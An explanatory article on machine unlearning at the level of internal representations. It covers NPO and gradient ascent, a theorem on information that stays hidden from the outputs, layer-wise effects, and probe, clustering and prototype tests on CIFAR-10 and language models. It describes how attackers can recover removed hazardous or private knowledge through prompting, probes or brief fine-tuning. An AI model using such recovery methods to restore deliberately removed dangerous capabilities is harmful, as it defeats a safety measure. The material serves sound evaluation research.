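# Removing knowledge from neural networks by reshaping their internal representations

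## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a network's representations?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it loses part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Developers may want to do this when a person asks a company to delete their records, a licence turns out not to cover a set of books, someone finds errors in the training data, or they do not want to release a language model that can help with building a weapon. Deleting the files is easy, but the trained model still carries their influence, as Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) point out in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*.

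Most unlearning methods train a network to change its outputs. Representation-level unlearning trains it to change its internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers do this because a network can stop giving an answer but still encode it, and anyone who can inspect the network's internals or train it further may then recover the answer.

### From input to output

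CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A photograph of a ship, for example, enters an image classifier as a grid of pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, the next layer does the same to the result, and so on through the network. An input's *representation* at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for it (the literature also says embedding, hidden state, activations or features). Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the last of these vectors as $h(x)$. In ResNet18, which many CIFAR-10 experiments use, this vector has 512 entries.

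The final layer is the *head*. It holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one offset $b_c$ for each class, and it computes a score for each class by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}_c = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$$

The class with the highest score becomes the label. Every score depends on the photograph only through $h(x)$, but the representation has 512 numbers and there are only ten scores, so $h(x)$ can contain a good deal of information about the photograph that affects none of the scores. For example, setting the head's weights for the unwanted class to zero stops the head from responding to that class but leaves the layers below unchanged. *FG-OrIU* (2026), a paper on repeated unlearning requests, treats this as a trivial method whose effect a newly trained head easily undoes.

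A language model follows the same path with different materials. Its input is a context, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has generated so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write one step of generation as a chain:

$$C \longrightarrow R = f(C) \longrightarrow V = WR + b \longrightarrow Z$$

Here $C$ is the context, $R$ the representation at the last hidden layer, $W$ and $b$ the head, $V$ a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $Z$ the next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $P(Z=i) = e^{V_i} / \sum_j e^{V_j}$, and the model samples from them. Suppose the context is a news sentence reporting that the MP Stuart McDonald has become the Scottish National Party's new treasurer, cut off just before the word "treasurer". If the model has learned the article,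 it gives "treasurer" a high probability. The model appends the sampled token to the context and runs the chain again.

A network produces many representations of the same passage. LLaMA2-7B, one of the models Reisizadeh and colleagues work with, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token in the context. "The representation" of a passage therefore depends on the layer and on the method of combining the token vectors. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, average the vectors over all token positions and rescale the result to length one, so a whole passage becomes a single point on a sphere. Other methods work on individual tokens at one chosen layer. A result for one of these choices may not hold for another.

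### Ten clusters

Each CIFAR-10 training photograph can be plotted as a point, using the 512 numbers in its representation as coordinates. In a well-trained classifier, the points form ten clusters, one for each class. Each cluster has a centre (the average of its points) and a spread (how far its points lie from that centre). Each centre also lies at some distance from the other centres and in some direction from the average of all points. *Local geometry* refers to these facts about how the representations of related inputs lie relative to one another and to their neighbours.

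Papyan and colleagues measured this geometry in three types of network on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and kept training well past the point where the networks classified essentially all their training images correctly. Each class's cluster shrank almost to a single point. The centres moved to equal distances from the overall average and to equal angles from each other, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. For ten classes, the angle between any two centres is about 96 degrees. The head's weight vector for each class also came to point in the direction of that class's centre. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern *neural collapse*.

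This picture is convenient for unlearning because what the network has learned about airplanes corresponds to one cluster, lying in one direction. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this correspondence and treats forgetting a class as removing its vector from the space.

Real networks don't fully match this ideal geometry. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, divided the spread within classes by the spread between class centres and tracked the ratio during training. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the clusters collapsed on the training photographs but not on new ones. This matters for unlearning because the photographs to forget come from the training data, where the clusters are tightest, while somebody trying to recover a forgotten class such as airplanes may well use new photographs.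 A method that relies on the ideal geometry therefore needs testing on both training and new photographs.

In a language model, the representations form two overlapping clouds of points, one from the passages to forget and one from the passages to keep, rather than ten labelled clusters. The degree of overlap is called *entanglement*. Tang and Khanna cite earlier experiments in which unlearning became harder as entanglement grew. This is to be expected, because the same weights compute both clouds, and a change that moves one tends to move the other.

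### What to forget, what to keep, and the expensive way of doing it

The *forget set* is the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data on which the network must keep performing. In image experiments, the forget set is usually a whole class or a selection of individual photographs. In language models, it consists of more specific information, such as facts, entities or a user's data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) draws this contrast to explain why the field needed new benchmarks.

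The one exact solution is to discard the network and train a new one from scratch, by the same procedure, on the retain set alone, so that the forget set cannot have influenced it. Retraining a large language model this way takes too much computation, particularly if deletion requests keep arriving. Researchers therefore train such a *retrained reference* only in experiments small enough to allow it, and use it as the standard for less demanding methods. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with retraining. Training involves chance, so retraining yields a distribution over models rather than one model. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance $\tau$. Le and colleagues apply this idea to the hidden layers, where the distribution of $h(x)$ in the unlearned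 network should lie within a tolerance of its distribution in the retrained one.

Researchers disagree about whether the retrained network should be the target. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, explicitly put thorough forgetting ahead of resemblance to it. These goals can conflict. A classifier retrained without airplanes still computes a vector for any airplane photograph, perhaps one close to its vectors for birds. There is no reason for all airplane photographs to produce the same vector, or for their vectors to be uninformative. A method that forces them all onto one vector therefore fails by Yoon and colleagues' definition, and they class methods that distort internal activations as "obfuscation" rather than unlearning.

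The right standard seems to depend on the reason for removing the material. If a patient asks a hospital to remove a record, it is enough that the network behaves as though it had never been trained on that record. For dangerous material, what matters is whether anyone can still extract it, not whether the network resembles one that was never trained on it.

The test beds for language models differ on exactly this:

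- TOFU consists of invented people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors; a model first learns all of them by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, and a model that never saw those authors provides the reference.
- MUSE uses real text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, take BBC news articles, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain, and separately the Harry Potter novels, where the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same books. It also has a retrained reference.
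- WMDP is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 4,157 of them; the version now in use, by the count in *ICCU* (2026), has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

WMDP has no reference model retrained without the relevant data, because the knowledge comes from general pretraining and not from a defined part of the training data. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. That is a fair point about terminology, but the problem WMDP represents is real. In the comments on a 2023 post about deep forgetting, the user aog observed that a model could learn to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks that are each harmless, which would leave no particular file to delete.

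### Three people who might want it back

Once a developer releases an unlearned model, whether the removed knowledge can be recovered depends on who is trying to recover it, so "unrecoverable" means something different for each kind of attacker.

Someone with query access can send prompts and read the replies. Knowledge is unrecoverable for this person if no prompt draws out the answer, including paraphrases, prompts in other languages and odd strings found by automated search. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge that suppressing the answer is enough against a casual user but not against one who searches systematically.

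Someone who can read activations can run the model, record its representations, and train a *probe* on them. A probe is a small model that tests what can be read from frozen representations. To check a classifier for airplanes, one would run it on photographs of airplanes and of other things, collect the vectors, fit a linear rule that separates the two groups, and try the rule on new photographs. If the rule works, the representation still contains the distinction, regardless of how the head uses it. Probes vary in strength. Li and colleagues used linear probes to look for answers to multiple-choice questions, while Reisizadeh and colleagues train probes that generate whole answers from a hidden layer. Because one probe may miss what another would find, "unrecoverable" here means only that a particular kind of probe, trained on a particular amount of data, could not recover the material.

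When someone can fine-tune the weights, removal can be tested by checking whether a small amount of training brings back more knowledge than it would teach a model that never had it. Removal can't mean that no amount of training will restore the knowledge, because anyone can teach the Harry Potter novels to a model that has never encountered them. The attacks in current experiments use little training. Tang and Khanna report one with 32 steps, and Reisizadeh and colleagues report one with 75. Li and colleagues also consider attackers who fine-tune a closed model through the provider's interface, which lets them change the weights without having access to the weights or activations.

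These are separate requirements, and *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), the post aog was commenting on, lists each one, using bioterrorism as its example. The model should withhold help under adversarial prompts. It should still fail tests of the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on a little dual-use biology. And it would be a bad sign if someone could train a probe on the model's internal states to predict whether a described procedure for making a bioweapon would work.

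Not every case requires all of this. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In behavioural suppression, the model merely stops producing the material. In representation-level attenuation, its internal encoding of the material gets weaker. True forgetting, as they define it, makes the model equivalent to a retrained one. They consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text, where the concern is that a user could get the model to recite a book. For hazardous knowledge they call for true forgetting, but they found no method that reliably achieves it. Their survey concentrates on gradient-based methods for language models, so this finding is less direct evidence about image classifiers.

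### Four ways to change the geometry

Most unlearning methods train the network on a weighted sum of two losses,

$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where a loss is a number that training tries to make small, $L_{\text{retain}}$ guards performance on the retain set, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance. In output-level unlearning, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is a function of the model's predictions; for example, it may penalise a high probability for the correct answer. In representation-level unlearning it is a function of the hidden representations, and the objectives fall into four families:

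- Collapse or scatter the cluster, either by contracting all forget-set representations to a single point, as Jung and colleagues do, or by spreading them out until they no longer form a group.
- Project the concept out, by finding the direction or directions that carry it and removing that component from the representations, as Le and colleagues do with the direction of the forgotten class.
- Displace the representations, by pushing them away from the retained material, as Tang and Khanna do, or towards a random direction, as in RMU, a widely used method that grew out of Li and colleagues' work on WMDP.
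- Train against a probe, by fitting a probe that extracts the forgotten material and changing the network until the probe fails, which Reisizadeh and colleagues do at several layers at once.

Collapsing, projecting and displacing all partly specify where the representations should end up. Training against a probe allows any arrangement from which the probe cannot extract the answer.

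## Why can a model stop giving an answer and still encode it?

The head discards part of the representation when it computes the scores, so training can fully minimize an output-level loss while the discarded part still contains the answer. Whether this happens depends on how training changes the weights, and the gradients of the usual losses make it likely.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method for language models, raises it again on the forget set $D_f$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write this as a loss to minimise:

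$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Some unlearning methods raise the prediction loss on an answer in the hope of roughly undoing the training that lowered it. This means minimizing the answer's log-probability, which has no lower bound because it goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can keep reducing it in two ways, by lowering the answer's score or by raising the scores of other tokens. Changes to the output head alone can do both.

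Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent by itself on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, and saw what they call catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improved briefly, then the model's general performance dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. With 1% of the authors to forget, the model came closest at the sixth gradient step to matching a model retrained without them, then rapidly got worse.

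Their remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and NPO keeps only the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. The two gradients are

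$$\nabla L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right], \qquad \nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\omega\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right], \qquad \omega = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}.$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, so training makes smaller updates for examples it has already suppressed. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tried that came meaningfully close to the retrained reference and kept most of the model's general performance.

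NPO is therefore more stable than gradient ascent, but for any single example it pushes the weights in the same direction, and only the size of the push differs. If gradient ascent puts no pressure on some part of the representation, NPO doesn't either.

### Where the push lands

Take a single token and follow the gradient backwards from the scores $V = WR + b$. Let $p$ be the vector of token probabilities, $e_y$ the vector with a 1 at the answer and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ the $k$-th row of $W$. Then

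$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial b} = e_y - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial w_k} = (e_y-p)_k\,R, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial R} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k .$$

The first two terms change the head. Only the third reaches the layers below.

Changing the offsets $b$ alone can stop a network from giving an answer, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*. They subtracted 15 from the offset of one class in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and changed nothing else. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the network no longer misclassified their images as the forgotten class. The method also worked on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes. The edit leaves every representation unchanged, and adding 15 back restores the original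 network exactly.

Zheng and colleagues present this edit as a diagnostic, not as a recommended method. But if a class never appears in the training data, each step of ordinary training also lowers its offset a little, since $e_y - p$ is negative for every class except the correct one. Continuing to train on the retain set therefore suppresses the missing class through its offset. Anyone who can read the head can also tell which class the developer removed from its abnormally low offset. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, likewise find that changing only the head is enough to pass the usual output tests.

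The push on the representation itself has a blind spot. It is the answer's row of $W$ minus a weighted average of all the rows. Suppose some direction $v$ has the same product $\lambda$ with every row. The push along $v$ is then

$$v\cdot\Big(w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big) = \lambda - \lambda\sum_k p_k = 0.$$

The same holds for any loss that depends only on the output probabilities. Training may still move the representation along $v$ as a side effect, because the earlier layers use the same weights for many directions and inputs. At the last layer, this movement does not change the loss.

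### A worked example

Consider a head with three tokens, a two-dimensional hidden state and no offsets:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wv = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving the hidden state along $v$ adds the same amount to all three scores, and softmax cancels a constant added to every score.

| Hidden state | Scores | Probabilities (approx.) |
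|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 5, 3, 2 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| (1, −3) | −1, −3, −4 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| (−1, 3) | 1, 3, 4 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 |
| (−1, −3) | −5, −3, −2 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 |

Nobody who sees only the output can distinguish (1, 3) from (1, −3). A probe on the second coordinate distinguishes them perfectly.

Suppose a developer wants to suppress the first token. At (1, 3), the gradient of its log-probability is about (0.35, 0). If gradient ascent could act directly on the hidden state, it would decrease the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. When the first coordinate reaches −1, the token's probability has dropped from 0.84 to 0.04, which looks like successful forgetting, but the probe on the second coordinate works as well as before.

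### The separation theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Let $S$ be the content of the answer, for example the name of the party's new treasurer. The theorem uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (natural-logarithm units) of information when both answers are equally likely.

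They call a direction $v$ of length one *ε-insensitive* for the head $W$ if $Wv$ is nearly constant across tokens:

$$\inf_{\lambda}\,\lVert Wv - \lambda\mathbf{1}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

In other words, a single constant $\lambda$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of every entry of $Wv$. In the worked example, $\varepsilon = 0$. They then split the representation into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

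Here $r_0$ is the average representation, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ when the answer is $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining fluctuation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. This split is always possible. The theorem adds two assumptions: $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, and $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of the prompt $C$ and of $S$. Under these,

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

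where $Z$ is the token that the model outputs and $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian. The head enters only the second bound, through $\varepsilon$. Someone could therefore adjust the head until $\varepsilon$ is zero, so that the output leaks nothing, and the lower bound on the information in the hidden state would not change.

The proof of the output bound starts by replacing one answer $s$ with another, $s'$, which shifts the scores by $(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})Wv$. Softmax cancels the constant part of this shift, and the rest changes each score by at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$. A change of at most $\delta$ in every score moves the output distribution by at most $\delta^2/2$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Averaging over two independently drawn answers gives $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$.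 For the bound on the hidden state, the proof uses only the coordinate along $v$, which cannot contain more information than all of $R$. That coordinate is a signal plus Gaussian noise, so a standard inequality gives a lower bound on the information in it.

If we change the first row of $W$ in the example from (2, 1) to (2, 1.1), the direction $v$ slightly affects the output. The first token's probability is 0.88 at (1, 3) and 0.80 at (1, −3). With this change, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and if the two states are equally likely, the variance of the second coordinate is 9. The output can therefore reveal at most $0.05^2 \times 9 = 0.0225$ nats about which state the model was in, while the hidden state contains the full 0.69 nats.

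### What the assumptions leave open

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that $\xi$ is independent of $S$, which implies that everything the representation encodes about the answer lies along $v$. In a real network, one would want to find out whether this is true.

The lower bound is also uninformative when $S$ has finitely many possible values, as the answer to a multiple-choice question does. The entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ is then zero, and the bound reduces to $I(S;R) \ge 0$, which is always true. The hidden state can still encode the answer in this case. If two equally likely answers sit at +3 and −3 along $v$ and the noise has variance 1, a direct calculation shows that the hidden state contains more than 0.68 of the answer's 0.69 nats.

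A more awkward problem is that the two bounds apply to different quantities, since the second holds the prompt fixed and the first does not. In the chain that Reisizadeh and colleagues use, $R = f(C)$, so fixing the prompt also fixes the representation. Only sampling noise remains in the output, and $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. Their independence assumption also conflicts with this chain, because in a deterministic network $\zeta$ is a function of the prompt and the answer, so it cannot be independent of both unless it is constant. If we instead assume only that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $S$, the same steps prove $I(S;Z) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$. This bound does not involve the prompt, so the two bounds become comparable.

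Even the repaired theorem proves only that such a network can exist, not that gradient ascent or NPO produces one. To support that second claim, Reisizadeh and colleagues rely on experiments in which trained probes recover answers from hidden layers.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove a related result without a noise model. An unlearned network can match a retrained network's output on every training input even though its representations follow a different distribution. To prove this, they take the retrained network and add a fixed vector to each forget-set representation, choosing a vector that the head maps to zero.

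### How much room real heads leave

A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 computes ten scores from 512 numbers, so at least 503 of the 512 dimensions satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$.

A language model's head has more outputs than inputs. GPT-2 Small's head turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so there need not be any direction in which the hidden state can change without affecting the scores. But Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found about a dozen directions that have very little direct effect on them. They computed the head's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each of 768 perpendicular directions, and the values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that such directions account for a substantial part of the hidden state's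 length.

These directions still affect the output indirectly. A language model rescales its hidden state to a standard size before the head, so a large component along an insensitive direction shrinks all the others and flattens the probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons in the final layer that change the model's confidence this way, with little effect on which token ranks first. An answer stored in these directions might therefore slightly affect the model's confidence. A dozen directions also can't hold much, so if unlearned language models encode a great deal of forgotten material, most of it is probably not in the last layer's insensitive directions.

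### Which layers change

An answer can also remain encoded below the last layer, so it is important to know where unlearning changes the network. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They started from SalUn, a popular method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. SalUn's loss is applied to the network's output, training it to give randomly chosen wrong labels to photographs of the forgotten class and correct labels to the rest.

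Habbati and colleagues kept the loss, training schedule and amount of computation fixed, and varied only which weights could change: those selected by SalUn, a random selection of the same size, or all of them. They tested each version on ResNet-18 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with three random seeds. All three versions reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero.

To see what survived, they averaged the final representations of five photographs from the forgotten class and checked whether new photographs of that class fell closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. The new photographs did so 93.2% of the time when SalUn selected which weights to change, 93.9% when the selection was random and 93.6% when any weight could change. The figure was 41.5% for a network retrained without the class and 25.5% for an untrained network. SalUn's choice of weights therefore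 made no measurable difference, and the forgotten class remained a tight cluster in all three cases.

Habbati and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient is already concentrated in the later layers before the method selects any weights. On CIFAR-10, the last two of the network's four blocks and the head hold about 92% of the forget loss's squared gradient, most of it in the final block and the head. On CIFAR-100, they hold about 81%. Most of the change therefore occurs in these layers whichever weights the method picks. The gradient on the retain set is about as concentrated, which suggests that this is a general property of trained networks of this type rather than specific to forgetting.

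Another experiment in the same study complicates the claim in the paper's title. Habbati and colleagues froze the final block and the head and trained only the earlier layers, about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and the cluster test still recovered the class 92.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. The concentration of updates in the late layers may explain why the choice of weights hardly mattered, but it cannot be why the class survived, because the class also survived when those layers were frozen. The loss is probably the cause, and Habbati and colleagues also conclude that removing the class would require changing what the objective optimises rather than which weights are updated.

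The study's evidence is strongest on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the cluster test gave 25.5% for both SalUn and the retrained network, so it did not distinguish them. The study also covers only one architecture, small images and the removal of whole classes.

The concentration in late layers does not seem to carry over to language models. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B with the TOFU benchmark. For each layer, they computed a measure that combines the sizes of the unlearning gradient and the prediction-loss gradient with how well the two align. The effect was much larger in the first third of the layers than in the middle or last third. It was also large in the output head, where it did not stabilize during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the head was rescaling its scores to keep lowering the loss, which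 has no lower bound. Because their measure depends on both gradient size and alignment, it is not directly comparable with the 92% figure.

A language model can encode a fact in its middle layers and use later layers to turn it into an answer. *TULIP* (2026) describes an experiment with two models, one trained on a set of facts and one that had never seen them. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the second model's hidden state at a middle layer with the first model's. The second model's remaining layers could then produce the right answer. Since those layers had never learned the fact, the transplanted state must already have contained it, and they only had to read it out. An output-level loss can therefore stop a model from giving the answer by damaging this readout, while the middle layer still encodes the fact.

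### Writing the loss on the representation

The alternative is to make $L_{\text{forget}}$ a function of $R$. The simplest example is the squared distance to a fixed point $c$, $\tfrac12\lVert R - c\rVert^2$, whose gradient is $R - c$. This loss does not depend on the head, so changing the head's weights or offsets cannot lower it. Training also now changes $R$ along insensitive directions. In the worked example with $c = (0,0)$, the gradient at (1, 3) is (1, 3), so the second coordinate, which gradient ascent did not change, now gets the larger update. If training moves both (1, 3) and (1, −3) all the way to $c$, no probe on that layer can tell them apart.

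But a loss on the representation can fail if it targets the wrong arrangement. Suppose that training instead pushes both states far from where they began by adding (10, 10) to each. They land on (11, 13) and (11, 7), which are exactly as far apart as before, so a probe needs only a new threshold. A loss on the last layer can also reach its minimum while a middle layer still encodes the fact, and someone who can read activations can attach a probe there. Finally, training may arrange the representations of the forget set as intended without doing the same for new photographs or paraphrased questions.

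Existing methods have these problems. RMU acts on hidden states and does better than NPO at unlearning hazardous biology when tested with multiple-choice questions. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues used a probe that generated free-form answers, they recovered more of that material from RMU's hidden layers than from NPO's. POUR projects out the direction of the forgotten class, but a linear probe by Yong and colleagues still identified that class far more often than it did in a retrained network.

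## How can one tell whether the structure is still there?

A network that has undergone unlearning can pass one test of its hidden layers and fail another. In each test, the tester freezes the network and uses a simple rule or a small trained model to look for the forgotten material in its representations. The tests differ in how much help the tester has, such as labelled examples, a copy of the original network, or a probe with many adjustable weights. More help makes a test more sensitive, but also makes it easier to find something the network never stored.

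### Looking for clusters without labels

Someone with no labels at all can still check whether the representations form groups. Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, did this with ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned one CIFAR-10 class. They ran standard clustering algorithms on the vectors from the last hidden layer, asking once for nine clusters and once for ten. If the forgotten class has dissolved into the others, nine clusters should fit better. If it still forms its own group, ten should. (They describe the vectors as coming from the forget set, but comparing nine clusters with ten only makes sense for photographs of all ten classes.)

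They judged the fit with three standard scores. The silhouette score, for example, compares a point's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score, averaged over all points, is near 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap. The Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices also compare the spread within clusters with the separation between them.

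Le and colleagues conclude that clustering could still recover the forgotten class after fine-tuning on the retain set, after gradient ascent, and after a gradient-masking method called MSG. They consider the class safe after retraining, after a contrastive method called FCS, and after DECAF, their own training objective.

These verdicts rest on very small differences. For the fine-tuned network, the silhouette score rose from 0.178 with nine clusters to 0.179 with ten, and the other two scores favoured nine. For DECAF, the silhouette score fell from 0.185 to 0.183. Le and colleagues give no run-to-run variation for these scores, so it is hard to know whether such small gaps are meaningful. The network unlearned by gradient ascent had a silhouette score of about 0.05 with either number of clusters, which suggests that it barely had clusters. Its accuracy on the nine retained classes had dropped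 to 37%.

The networks that failed the clustering test also failed the output test, since they still labelled between 15% and 31% of the forgotten class correctly. No network in this experiment passed the output test but still showed a clear tenth cluster. Such a case would be strong evidence that the structure was still there, because clustering doesn't use labels.

### A prototype from a few photographs

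Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, give the tester a handful of labelled photographs of the forgotten class. The tester averages their representations to get a *prototype* $p$, then assigns a new photograph with representation $h$ to the class whose prototype is closest. This rule is equivalent to a linear head. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert h-p\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\langle h,p\rangle + \lVert p\rVert^2 .$$

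The first term is the same for every class, so the closest prototype has the highest value of $2\langle h,p\rangle - \lVert p\rVert^2$. This is an ordinary class score with weight vector $2p$ and offset $-\lVert p\rVert^2$.

The tester can therefore write these numbers into the forgotten class's row of the head without any training. The other classes keep their old rows. Ha and colleagues blend the new row with the unlearned one so that accuracy on the retained classes drops by no more than 1%.

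This restored accuracy on the forgotten class across a range of unlearning methods, sometimes from a single photograph. Fine-tuning on a few photographs for one epoch mostly failed. It partly worked against one method, Boundary Shrink, but badly damaged the rest of the network. A tester who had tried only fine-tuning might have wrongly concluded that the network had lost its knowledge of the class.

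One photograph can be enough because the clusters are tight. If a class's points have a mean squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from their centre, the average of $k$ randomly chosen points has a mean squared distance of $\sigma^2/k$ from it. When $\sigma$ is small compared with the distances between classes, even $k=1$ gives a usable prototype. Habbati and colleagues' test of SalUn, described in the previous section, also used prototypes, with five photographs for each.

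The prototype test relies on a class's average being representative of its points. If the forgotten class's points lie along a long thin band that passes between other classes, many of them may be closer to another class's centre than to their own, even though a line could still separate them from the other classes.

### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its weights from data, so it can ignore the directions in which a class varies and use those that separate the class from others. Gao and colleagues trained such probes on the last hidden layer of unlearned image classifiers, using labelled photographs of every class, from both the forget set and the retain set. They then measured the probes' accuracy on the forgotten classes.

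They also tested a nearest-centre rule, which is the prototype test with each average taken over all of a class's photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten classes, which were one class on CIFAR-10 and 20 of the 200 classes on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10: output | Nearest centre | Linear probe | Tiny-ImageNet: output | Nearest centre | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
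| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 80.3 | 92.5 | 1.0 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 3.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 62.7 | 85.3 | 9.7 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 55.3 | 74.8 | 5.5 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 52.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 54.7 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 47.1 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 30.4 |

"Random labels" trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. SCRUB trains a copy of the network so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set but match them elsewhere. UNSIR uses specially generated noise to damage the network's knowledge of the forgotten class, then repairs the rest.

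On CIFAR-10, the random-label method and SalUn each lowered the probe's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Gao and colleagues also tracked the random-label method during training. Output accuracy on the forgotten class dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout, so stopping later would not have helped.

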